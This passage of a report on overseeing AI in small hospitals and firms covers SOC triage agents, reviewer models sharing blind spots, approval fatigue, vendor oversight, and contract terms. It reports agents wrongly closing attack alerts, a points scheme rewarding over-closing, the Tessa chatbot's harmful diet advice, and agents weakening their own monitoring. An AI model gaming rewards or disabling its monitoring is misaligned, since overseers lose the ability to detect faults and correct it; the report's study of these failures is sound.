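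*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on a more realistic task. The model received only the alert and had to search the logs for evidence, whereas Jajodia and colleagues had given it the network recording behind each alert. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. All five designs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made a few searches and then decided, did best.

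The agents' records show three main problems:

- Agents treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but only 30% when they found some.
- Asking an agent to check its own answer made things worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones. In another, it corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
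- Agents didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a person would probably never look at a dismissed alert again.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system to fix these problems. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges the verdict. A third acts as judge and can ask for more evidence before it closes an alert. The system missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3%) and sent people about 12 false alarms.

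These results probably overstate how well the system would work elsewhere. Tsegai and colleagues tested it on the same alerts they had used to find the problems. The attacks were also unusually similar. Two detection rules, both about failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught more attack alerts than the new system did, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known that in advance, but a test on such similar attacks shows little about how the system would handle a wider range.

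*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 4, a current model, on a simulated company network in November 2026. Ordinary detection software found 39 attacks, and Gemini 4 then decided which alerts people should see. It reduced false alarms from about 33 a day to 3 and cost about one cent per alert. But it closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, so nobody would have been told about them. When Gemini 4 could use tools to investigate, it missed nine attacks instead of 12, but let through about nine false alarms a day.

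Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide and by improving how the system gathers related evidence before the model sees it. The second change made the bigger difference. The most serious alerts now go straight to people, and the model can close any other alert only if it is at least 90% confident that the alert is harmless. In the first test, 25 of the attacks the system detected depended on the model's verdict, and the model dismissed none of them. On fresh data it dismissed 4 of 23, which is a better guide to how it would perform in use.

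| Test | Model | Real attacks missed | False alarms passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jajodia and colleagues, evidence supplied | GPT-5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Jajodia and colleagues, evidence supplied | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, best of five designs | GPT-4.1 | 91 of 225 | About 1 of 1,022 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, with challenger and judge | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 225 | About 12 of 1,022 |
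| Canale, model decides every alert | Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 | 3.3 a day |
| Canale, model's decisions limited, fresh data | Gemini 4 | 4 of 23 | 5.8 a day |

(The Tsegai rows count attack alerts, and one attack can cause many. The last row counts only the attacks that depended on the model's verdict.)

The table suggests that the quality of the evidence matters at least as much as the choice of model. This is a problem for small organisations because getting good evidence takes setup work: someone has to connect the logs, choose the rules and decide which alerts the agent may close. A vendor could do much of this once for many customers. An agent also can't investigate a fault that never triggers an alert. Canale's whole system detected only 17% of attacks of kinds its designer hadn't used to tune it.

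The way a vendor trains an agent can also make it close alerts too readily. Canale trained a small model by giving it points for its decisions. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns an average of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, and sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that maximised its points would close an alert to which it gave a 35% chance of being an attack.

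Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six separate runs. Canale suggests that the points system was the cause but couldn't test this directly. A vendor that advertises how many alarms its agent removes has a similar incentive, so customers should also ask how many alerts about real problems it wrongly closes.

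Letting the agent mark alerts as uncertain can reduce wrong verdicts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) argues that avoiding wrong verdicts is worth more than reducing uncertain ones, because an agent that reliably handles some alerts still saves analysts time. At a small hospital, though, someone has to investigate the uncertain alerts, which are likely to be the hardest. If the agent resolved eight of ten alerts a month, a technician would have to investigate the other two without having worked on the first eight.

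### Whether agents help people investigate

An agent could also assist a person instead of deciding alone. Banstola and colleagues worked through eight real alerts twice, once by hand and once with their agent, and reported that the agent saved about 40% of the time. The second attempt at each alert was easier because they already knew the case. The four alerts they first did by hand took 64 minutes by hand and 28 with the agent. The four they first did with the agent took 40 minutes with it and 42 by hand. Comparing only first attempts gives a saving of 37% (64 minutes against 40), but the alerts were different and there were only four in each group. The testers had also built the agent.

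*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a larger study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, compared analysts working on simulated alerts with and without an AI product from Dropzone AI. Those with the AI were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate, according to the alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency*. The study had 148 participants but only two scenarios, and the alliance carried it out in partnership with Dropzone AI.

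Both studies tested people who knew how to investigate an alert, so they don't show how much an agent would help someone who doesn't. One of Banstola's cases suggests that the difference could be large. An alert reported a possible attack on a database. The agent agreed and recommended that the university isolate the server and block the sender. The analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself. The agent found that someone had requested an ordinary image, and that the word "Reverse" in the file name had set off the alert. It changed its verdict to a probable false alarm.

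The agent was able to do the necessary check but didn't, and a technician without security training might have isolated the server. An expert could prevent some of these mistakes by writing better instructions. The agent's published instructions tell it to inspect the traffic, avoid relying too much on VirusTotal, and check whether an alert matches what happened. A small organisation could use instructions like these without employing the person who wrote them, but it would still need help with any that depended on its own systems.

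### Whether a reviewer shares the blind spots of what it reviews

The main objection to using one AI to check another is that both may make the same mistakes. Suppose a clinic's software drafts 1,000 notes a week, 10 of them contain a serious error, and a second AI normally catches 90% of errors. If the two make mistakes independently, about one bad note a week gets through. But if half the errors are of a kind that neither AI can detect, the reviewer catches only 90% of the other five, and between five and six get through. Testing the reviewer on errors made up by staff might not reveal this problem, because it could still catch 90% of those. The clinic would need to test it on real mistakes by the drafting software that a person had found.

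Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

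The Tsegai results show that agents built on the same model share many misses, but not all. All five agent designs used GPT-4.1, and all five missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, they would have had only about nine in common. At least one design caught each of the other 199 alerts, or 88% of the total, while the best single design caught 60%. The same model can therefore find many of its own misses if it searches in a different way. But escalating every alert that any of the five designs flagged would also have sent people 143 false alarms.

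Using a different model for monitoring is the most obvious remedy, but models from different companies make similar errors, which limits how much this can help. In the Stanford study of head scans, all five monitoring models sometimes repeated the product's mistake. A small deployer may also not know which model is inside the products it buys. Two vendors could be using the same one, so it's worth asking both before paying for a second check.

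Giving the reviewer better evidence probably helps more. A reviewer that sees only a drafted note can judge whether it sounds plausible, and a note with the wrong dose often does. If the reviewer can also see the prescription, it can compare the two. The agent that misjudged the image request corrected itself once it looked at the traffic, with no change of model. When agents in the Tsegai study made their decisions worse by reviewing them, they often had no new evidence. In one design, 74 of 95 changes of mind happened without a new record.

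Hiding the first agent's reasoning from the reviewer also helps. In the system with a challenger and a judge, the judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no correct ones.

Fixed rules are useful because they don't depend on a language model's judgement. A clinic could require a person to check every note that changes a dose, however confident the AI is. Such rules also miss mistakes, as the broken alerts in Boston showed, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as the model. A small organisation would do well to start with a few rules about the most dangerous mistakes and use the AI reviewer for everything else.

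### How agents make people worse at overseeing them

When a person has to approve an agent's actions, the agent's design affects how well they can judge those actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current designs weaken the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

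The first problem is how often agents ask for permission. Someone who has to approve one step after another develops "approval fatigue" and stops reading the requests closely. That person is usually also using the agent to get their own work done, and examining each step delays it.

Agents also produce plans, searches and reports faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it is fluent or includes citations. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said. A report that an agent writes in a few minutes could take a technician an hour to check properly, and the technician will usually have no obvious reason to do so.

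Like Bainbridge's plant operators, people who delegate investigations get less practice at them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who rely on AI while learning a task may never develop the skills, which is the bigger risk for a small hospital. A technician who spends a year approving an agent's reports instead of investigating alerts could learn very little.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in which poor oversight affects later agents. Developers often train models on people's responses, and if those include approvals that people gave without reading, the next agent may learn that careless work is acceptable.

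Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers make users stop and think at important moments, and design agents whose actions people can follow. They want deployers to rotate the job of overseer, preserve people's skills and train staff to notice fatigue. The recommendations for developers suit small organisations best, because the developer does the work. A hospital with one technician can't rotate the job of overseer. Mitchell and colleagues also say that testing agents comprehensively costs too much for most deployers, so a small one would have to rely on somebody else's tests.

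Many of these problems are less serious for an agent that only investigates and reports. It rarely needs permission, and a mistake in its report does no harm until someone acts on it. An agent that can switch off a model, change a threshold or isolate a server needs much closer oversight. A small organisation could sensibly begin with an agent that can read records but not change anything.

Even the leading developers have trouble monitoring their own agents. In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported that its automated monitors had mostly missed one kind of misbehaviour by a new model, and that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. OpenAI has specialists to investigate such cases, but a small deployer might never learn of one. Small deployers should therefore keep their logs and monitoring settings where the agent can't change them, and have someone other than the agent check regularly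 that the monitoring is still on.

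## Vendors as the overseers in practice

Small organisations usually hand oversight of their AI to vendors through ordinary purchases and default settings, and few ever decide to do so. Suppose a hospital's record system gains a sepsis model in a routine upgrade. The vendor has already chosen how to measure the model's accuracy and the score at which it alerts a nurse. The technician who installs the upgrade has no reason to change these settings, so they stay. A year later the vendor adds a dashboard to monitor the model and sets the dashboard's limits. Later still, it replaces the model on its own release schedule. By then the vendor decides what counts as a failure and is responsible for looking for it, though the hospital's board has never discussed the arrangement.

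Vendors often leave settings such as thresholds to the customer. Epic said that health systems had to set their own thresholds for its sepsis model. But if nobody at a hospital knows how to choose a threshold, the hospital will use the vendor's default.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the model. Suppose ten patients develop sepsis and the model flags seven of them, but four only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. A dashboard that counts every flag shows a sensitivity of 70%, while one that counts only flags raised before the order shows 30%. AI Health Pulse's *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* criticises sales demonstrations because a model can earn a perfect score without changing what anyone on the ward does.

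The default response to an alert is also easy to overlook. If a monitor sends its alerts to someone who left last year, or to the vendor's own support queue, the hospital may never learn that its model has a problem.

### What Epic's monitoring suite does

Epic also offers a free tool for monitoring the models that run in its record system. It released the tool, now called Seismometer, as open source in May 2024. Seismometer works on other developers' models as well as Epic's own, and breaks results down by age, sex and race or ethnicity, according to HLTH's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* (2024). Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) adds that the tool includes a common monitoring template, so a hospital doesn't have to design a new report for each model.

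Epic's validation tool mainly helps by automating data mapping, or matching each item the tool needs to the place where the hospital stores it. Seth Hain, Epic's senior vice president of research and development, called this the most time-consuming part of validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. Independent auditors have the same complaint. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), one government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what a dataset's tables and columns meant and how to combine them.

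| Oversight task | What Epic's suite does | What it leaves to the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defining failure | Supplies a template of standard measures | Choosing the outcome to predict, the alert threshold and the worst acceptable result |
| Detecting it | Collects the data, calculates the measures and compares groups of patients | Recording true outcomes, looking at the results, having enough cases |
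| Interpreting the signal | Shows which groups have worse results | Finding out why |
| Deciding what to do | Nothing beyond supplying figures | Changing the threshold, calling the vendor or switching the model off |
| Answering for the result | Produces figures for a report | Everything else |

The hospital's outcome data are essential. UC San Diego's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations* reports that Hain described the suite as a way for health systems to combine their own outcome data with information about the models. According to Sunknowledge's *Epic Launches Open-Source Tool for AI Model Testing in Healthcare*, the suite didn't cover generative AI at launch. It therefore couldn't have checked the note-drafting software that small hospitals are now most likely to have.

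Epic's tool is also free only in that it has no licence fee. Epic publishes the code mostly as Jupyter notebooks, which data scientists use to run code and display the results on one page. Michigan Medicine used the tool to validate its sepsis model (Gamble, 2025, *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models*), but it already had the researchers who had exposed the weaknesses of the model's first version. A hospital with one IT technician would need someone to set up the notebooks and explain the results.

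Because the code is public, outsiders can check the calculations, which they can't do with a closed dashboard. But they still can't check the choices each hospital makes when it fills in the template.

### Why a vendor might be a good overseer

A vendor knows things about its product that no customer can find out, such as which inputs the model depends on most, what changed in the last update and which kinds of patient were rare in the training data. If a laboratory code changes, the vendor can look up whether the model uses it, while a hospital might have to infer this from months of odd results.

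The vendor can also monitor many sites at once. A small hospital might need 22 months to notice that its sepsis model has become moderately worse, but a vendor with results from 25 such hospitals could notice in under a month if the cause was common to all of them. It can then fix the fault once for everybody, but the fix helps only those who install it. Many organisations kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after the better one came out.

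Vendors also have a reputation to protect, but how much that helps depends on the chance of being caught. Say a vendor discovers that its model is missing patients. If it tells customers, it will lose an amount D in refunds and cancelled contracts. If it keeps quiet, it will lose a larger amount, L, but only if someone finds out, which has probability p. A vendor that cares only about money will tell its customers if p × L is greater than D. With invented figures of $200,000 for D and $5 million for L, such a vendor would keep quiet if p were below 4%.

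A small hospital would probably never discover such a fault on its own, but a university hospital with the same product might, as Michigan did with Epic's, and the bad publicity would reach every customer. Small hospitals are therefore safer with products that large research hospitals also use than with products sold only to small clinics. Preferably, the research hospitals would use the same version with similar settings.

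### Delve and the conflict of interest

A small organisation that can't inspect a software company often asks for its SOC 2 report instead. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant examines whether a company has the security measures it claims. The report doesn't show whether an AI system gives correct answers, but it may be the only outside check a clinic sees before letting a company process patient records.

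Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits, and reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company of fraud. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any independent review, and that audit firms simply signed them. DeepDelver also alleges that the company gave clients ready-made evidence of events that never happened, such as minutes of board meetings.

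In the investigation's best-known finding, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports (99.8%) contained identical boilerplate text, including grammatical errors, according to the consultancy blog Development Corporate. The newsletter Analytics Drift turned this into a claim that the 493 reports were 99.8% identical to each other, which is a much stronger allegation.

Delve denied the accusations. In a blog post on 20 March, reported in Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it argued that compliance platforms commonly use a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, so reports naturally overlap, and that its templates were only starting points for customers to edit. This is a reasonable explanation for the shared text, but it doesn't address the more serious allegation that the conclusions came before the evidence. Counting matching sentences can't settle that question, though dated drafts of the reports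 could help.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that in early April the founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" by an attacker who was not a real whistleblower. By then the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik says that someone bought the product under false pretences, stole internal data and mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. He also concedes that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He offered every active customer a free new audit, stopped all automation involved in the audit process, and promised customers direct contact with their auditors.

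None of these steps is an admission of fraud. No charge or court ruling seems to have followed, so the accusations remain unproven. *Delve into compliance theatre*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, nevertheless found them credible and argued that the case raises questions about the whole compliance industry.

DeepDelver's account of being a Delve customer is useful partly because it reflects badly on the customer. The writer's company knew Delve's standard policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it didn't have time to rewrite them. If the account is true, the vendor and the customer both wanted a quick pass, while the customer's own clients, who needed an accurate report, had no part in the process. The same thing could happen with AI monitoring, where a vendor wants to renew its contract and a busy manager wants a green dashboard to show the board, but patients never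 see the dashboard.

DeepDelver also recalls being told that no Delve client had ever failed an audit. That should worry a buyer. Suppose one company in five has a serious security gap. If auditors catch 80% of these companies, a company that passes still has about a 5% chance of having a gap. If auditors pass everyone, the chance remains 20%, so a pass gives the buyer no information.

### Tessa and the unannounced change

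Vendors can also change a product after the customer has checked it. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help people at risk of eating disorders. University researchers had designed it to give only answers people had written in advance, and tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women. A company called Cass ran the chatbot.

In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried the chatbot Tessa. She reported in a post that it recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day.

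Cass said that it had upgraded its system the year before, adding a feature that used generative AI to answer questions, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that the charity would never have approved it. Both accounts could be true, since a contract can allow upgrades without requiring the supplier to announce them.

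After the upgrade, NEDA could learn little from the trial about the product it was offering, because the researchers had tested a chatbot that couldn't generate its own answers. A hospital has the same problem if it tests a model carefully in January and gets a new version in June.

Most monitoring software wouldn't have helped. The number of conversations might not have changed, and there was no outcome to measure, because a user who received bad advice would probably just have left. But NEDA could have caught the fault without knowing about the upgrade if a member of staff had asked Tessa the same risky questions every week, such as how to lose weight fast, and read the answers. If the new feature gave harmful advice only 5% of the time, 60 questions would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one bad answer. This check takes an hour or two and some knowledge of eating disorders,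 which the charity had.

### CrowdStrike and common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables many sites, or both a system and its monitor, at once. The standard example is the security company CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 to its endpoint detection and response (EDR) software.

The update's new instructions for spotting attacks referred to 21 pieces of data, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it crashed, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed too. A program that was supposed to reject faulty updates had a bug and let this one through. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate.

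Some cautious customers had set the software to stay one version behind, and had good reason to think this gave them control over their updates. The setting didn't protect them, because it applied to new versions of the program and not to these frequent instruction files.

After CrowdStrike's faulty update, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they examined, though CrowdStrike objected that they hadn't confirmed this with the hospitals. To fix many of the computers, someone had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If that took 15 minutes per computer, a technician with 200 computers would need 50 hours.

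Shared faults are worse than the same number of separate ones because nobody nearby can help. Suppose 40 hospitals each lose their systems for one day in 500. If the failures are unrelated, one of the hospitals fails about every two weeks, and its patients can go to the next hospital. If one vendor's updates cause all the failures, all 40 hospitals fail on the same day and cannot take each other's patients, although each loses no more days than before. Lipskiy and Flowerday observe in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* that most governance of healthcare AI still concentrates on model development, local validation and one-time compliance, and pays little attention to failures across sites.

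When one vendor supplies both the model and the monitor, the same fault can also affect both and go undetected. If an update matches the model's creatinine input to the wrong column in the hospital's records, a monitor that relies on the same matching will compare wrong values with other wrong values and find nothing unusual. Automated data mapping saves a hospital much work, but someone should occasionally compare a few values on the dashboard with the patients' charts.

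EDR is still worth keeping, since an outage of a few days usually costs much less than a successful ransomware attack. After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over their timing. Staging should work even better for AI models. Security updates are urgent because attackers won't wait, but a sepsis model that has worked acceptably for a year can usually run for another fortnight while larger hospitals try the new version.

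Insurers such as At-Bay and Coalition are becoming another source of concentration. According to a 2026 survey, insurers supply security services to 35% of the American small businesses that outsource security. One advantage over other vendors is that the insurer pays when an attack gets through. But if an insurer chooses the same tool for thousands of firms, one bad update can hit all of them. The insurer that failed to stop an attack may also decide whether the victim's claim is valid. And if insurers start to monitor AI in the same way, they will have most reason to look for faults that lead to claims, while a model may miss a few septic patients without ever causing one.

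### Who checks the oversight tools

In 2023, hardly anyone had systematically tested the tools, though a small buyer might hope that somebody had. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools published or promoted by governments and international bodies. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found to be problematic. That is seven of the 18 tools that the review covered, according to the count in VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*.

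One of the three measures was the four-fifths rule, which comes from American employment law. It treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. The rule is simple to program, but it can give the wrong answer outside hiring. Suppose a sepsis model monitors two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 cases of sepsis in each. It flags 200 patients in the first group, 80 of whom have sepsis, and 180 in the second, 50 of whom have it. The second group's flag rate is 90% of the first's, so the model passes, although it misses 20 septic patients in the first group and 50 in the second.

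Kaye and Dixon also found that quality checks on the tools were inconsistent, and that the tools often lacked features people expect of ordinary products, such as full documentation or a way to get problems fixed. Companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the tools, and they also make many of the systems the tools measure.

The review is three years old and covered public guidance and code, not the commercial dashboards that vendors sell to small hospitals. It called for a proper system for testing such tools. Until one exists, a small buyer has no easy way to tell whether a commercial product is any better.

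Ojewale and colleagues looked at a much wider range, sorting 390 audit tools by what they help an auditor do and interviewing 35 people who build or use them. They counted 184 tools for setting standards, many of them statements of principle or checklists, 116 for analysing performance, 43 for discovering harms, 13 for campaigning for a remedy and only two for communicating the results. Some tools fell into more than one group. Like Epic's suite, the tools therefore offer plenty of help with measuring a system but little with finding out what has gone wrong or getting somebody to fix it.

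One auditor interviewed, who worked at a start-up, wasn't convinced that some popular measurement methods were valid. The most popular performance tool on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's answer. Ojewale and colleagues cite researchers who argue that people easily misuse its results. About 30% of performance tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of tools overall, so outsiders often can't inspect the calculations.

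Auditors found it hard to get independent access too. One complained that companies mostly give access to people who will praise the technology. The sample came partly from the researchers' own contacts and mostly from North America, and few of those interviewed worked with organisations as small as a rural hospital. But if professional auditors struggle to get data from a vendor, a hospital's IT technician is unlikely to do better.

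### Contract terms that would let a small deployer check

The most reliable way to get data and notice from a vendor is to require both in the contract. The cases above suggest eight terms.

| Term | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| A trial on the deployer's own past cases before payment, with outcomes the deployer defines | Finding out whether the product works locally |
| Export of all inputs, outputs, scores and version numbers | Checking the vendor's figures, or paying someone else to |
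| Written notice before any change to the model, thresholds or metrics | Testing again after the change |
| The right to delay non-urgent updates and go back to the old version | Letting larger customers find the faults first |
| Prompt notice of serious faults found at other customers | Learning from failures elsewhere |
| Freedom to share test results with other customers and researchers | Comparing products, and making concealment riskier |
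| Direct contact with whoever audited the vendor | Confirming that the audit took place |
| A deadline for repairs, with the right to leave without penalty | Getting a response to a problem |

AI Health Pulse recommends the first of these and notes that every health system can ask for it before buying. The last addresses a common complaint among AI auditors. In an earlier survey that Ojewale and colleagues cite, over 65% of them said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to deal with problems by a set date.

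These rights are useful only to a deployer that can exercise them. A hospital that receives a file with 50,000 model scores still needs someone to analyse it, and a notice of changes achieves nothing if nobody reads it. The export clause is still worth having, because without it no outside expert can help later.

Small deployers mostly lack the bargaining power to get the whole list. A hospital that pays $50,000 a year to a vendor with $100 million in revenue provides 0.05% of that revenue, and the vendor can afford to lose it. Some hospitals, like Grande Ronde, don't control their own record system. Changing record systems is also so expensive and disruptive that a hospital's threat to leave is hard to believe.

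Buyers have more power where vendors compete for new customers. DeepDelver's company got Delve's price down from $15,000 to $6,000 by mentioning a competitor. It negotiated over price, as small buyers usually do, but not over how the audit would work. A clinic choosing between two note-drafting products could also ask for notice of changes and an export of its data, which cost a vendor very little. If a vendor refused, the clinic would learn something about that vendor.

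Small organisations need to negotiate together for the more expensive terms. Two hundred hospitals of that size would provide 10% of the same vendor's revenue. The Digital Medicine Society's planned standard contract terms could help by giving them all the same list to ask for. Hospitals that get their software through a larger institution can also ask it to include them in whatever rights it has negotiated.

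A small organisation that can get only one term in its contract with a vendor should probably choose notice of changes. It can do some checks itself, such as asking a chatbot a fixed list of questions or having a nurse list each month the septic patients who got no warning. These checks are most valuable in the weeks after an update, and without notice the organisation won't know when an update has happened.

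## Remote and shared experts for hospitals and schools

One person could analyse a vendor's data for dozens of small hospitals, much as analysts in managed detection and response (MDR) serve many firms. No one seems to have trialled such a service for AI oversight. The nearest evidence comes from a simulation at two British hospital trusts, from intensive care units that get specialist advice by video, and from a school district whose central safety team reviews alerts for every school.

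### How a hub and a site divide the work

In a shared service, a central team (the hub) supplies the expertise, and each hospital or school (the site) supplies local knowledge and makes the final decisions. The five oversight tasks could be divided like this:

| Task | Hub | Site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defining failure | Proposes measures and limits, and estimates how many alarms each would cause | Chooses limits that suit its patients and staffing |
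| Detecting it | Runs the statistics and compares sites | Records outcomes and reports anything odd |
| Interpreting the signal | Checks whether other sites have the same problem | Explains what has changed locally |
| Deciding what to do | Recommends a response | Makes the change, or authorises the hub to make it |
| Answering for the result | Keeps a record of what it found and advised | Explains the decision to patients, the board and regulators |

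IHI's *AI Governance*, advice drawn from leaders of ten healthcare organisations, recommends a similar principle of "central coordination with local accountability". It adds that everyone should know who has control, how to report harm and whom to contact when an AI system performs badly.

Nearly every row of the table depends on someone at the site having time to answer the hub's questions. The hub's time is limited too. Two analysts who each work 1,800 hours a year and share 40 hospitals can give each hospital 90 hours a year, or less than two hours a week. That is enough to read the figures and follow up an alarm, but not to review many patient charts.

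### Monitoring hospitals without collecting their records

A hub needs data from its sites, but hospitals are reluctant to send patients' records elsewhere. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a way to avoid this at two large NHS trusts. Two commercial AI products read 1,462 existing chest X-rays on computers inside the hospitals' networks. Monitoring software there analysed the results, and only aggregated figures that didn't identify patients went to a central dashboard, on average 20 seconds after the software received an image.

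The software monitors whether the images look unusual, whether the AI reports each finding more or less often than expected, and how often human readers accept the AI's answers. None of these checks requires a confirmed diagnosis.

To monitor findings, FAMOS uses a cumulative sum chart adjusted for each patient's age and sex. Suppose the AI normally reports a certain finding in 10% of patients of a given age and sex. If the odds of a report doubled, it would report the finding in about 18%. Each X-ray with the finding therefore adds ln(0.18/0.10), or about 0.6, to a running score, and each X-ray without it subtracts about 0.1. The score tends to fall while the rate stays at 10% and to rise if the rate reaches 18%.

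At the first trust, these charts signalled a change for three findings from one product and one from the other. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because each chart had about a 5% risk of a false alarm and Luis and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of charts.

The image check flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, and about 90% of those had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient. But its threshold was set to flag a little under a tenth of the images regardless of their quality, and the study doesn't report how many poor images the check missed.

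Four human readers at each trust reviewed 18 cases in each of ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the AI was stable at the first trust but rose from about 70% to 83% at the second, according to the study's statistical model. The readers at the second trust were junior doctors who fitted the reviews around their clinical work, while those at the first were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside. The junior doctors may have become less careful, or they may have learned that the AI was usually right. Luis and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no confirmed diagnoses. A hub that saw this pattern would need someone to check a sample of the AI answers that its readers had accepted.

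FAMOS wasn't a live deployment, and nobody used its results to treat patients. The study didn't test whether staff would respond to the alarms or what the service would cost. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, so the second trust's image and findings data was gone before the researchers could extract it. A small hospital should find out how long a shared service keeps data, because investigators may need it months after a patient is harmed.

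Luis and colleagues also analysed each trust separately, so they didn't test whether pooling solves a small hospital's shortage of cases. Each month, every hospital could send the hub its number of septic patients and how many of them the model caught, and the hub could simply add up the figures. Getting 25 hospitals to define and count sepsis in the same way would be the hard part.

### What templates and advice can supply

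Most of the shared help that small hospitals can get today is written advice. One of the more practical examples is the *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals*, which the Kansas Health Institute published in August 2026 with additions for rural hospitals. It accompanies a policy template that a hospital completes by ticking boxes and filling in names. The guide's time estimates for the whole template add up to 11 to 17 hours for one person, not counting meetings or collecting information.

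The guide allows for one or two people filling every role in a small hospital, but it recommends that the hospital write down who is responsible for what and name a backup for critical tasks. It also recommends that a clinical leader or quality officer review alert thresholds, rather than the IT department or the vendor. That would be a real change for a hospital like Iowa Specialty, where the cybersecurity team handles most AI oversight. The guide also notes that sepsis models may be designed for a faster response than a rural night shift can manage.

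Filling in a template doesn't replace testing, though. KHI acknowledges that many critical access hospitals lack the resources to validate an AI tool on their own patients. It tells them to ask the vendor whether the tool has been tested in a comparable hospital and, if not, to record "Not validated, documented limitation". This is better than a blank field, and it may embarrass some vendors into doing the tests. But the hospital still has to decide whether to use an untested sepsis model, and a completed form could make that decision look more careful than it was.

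The American Hospital Association goes further, advising rural hospitals to require annual revalidation of all their AI tools. But a small hospital sees too few sepsis cases in a year to detect a moderate fall in a tool's sensitivity. Most small hospitals could follow this advice properly only by pooling their cases or relying on someone else's test.

Neither the Kansas guide nor the advice from the two national bodies reports whether hospitals that followed it found more faults. The University of Iowa comes closer to being a shared expert, because someone there vets vendors for Iowa Specialty Hospital.

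### What remote intensive care has achieved

Hospitals have been bringing in intensive care specialists by video for more than two decades, so there is far more evidence on this practice than on shared AI oversight. In some programmes a remote team watches patients continuously, and in others a specialist joins the local staff by video for a daily round.

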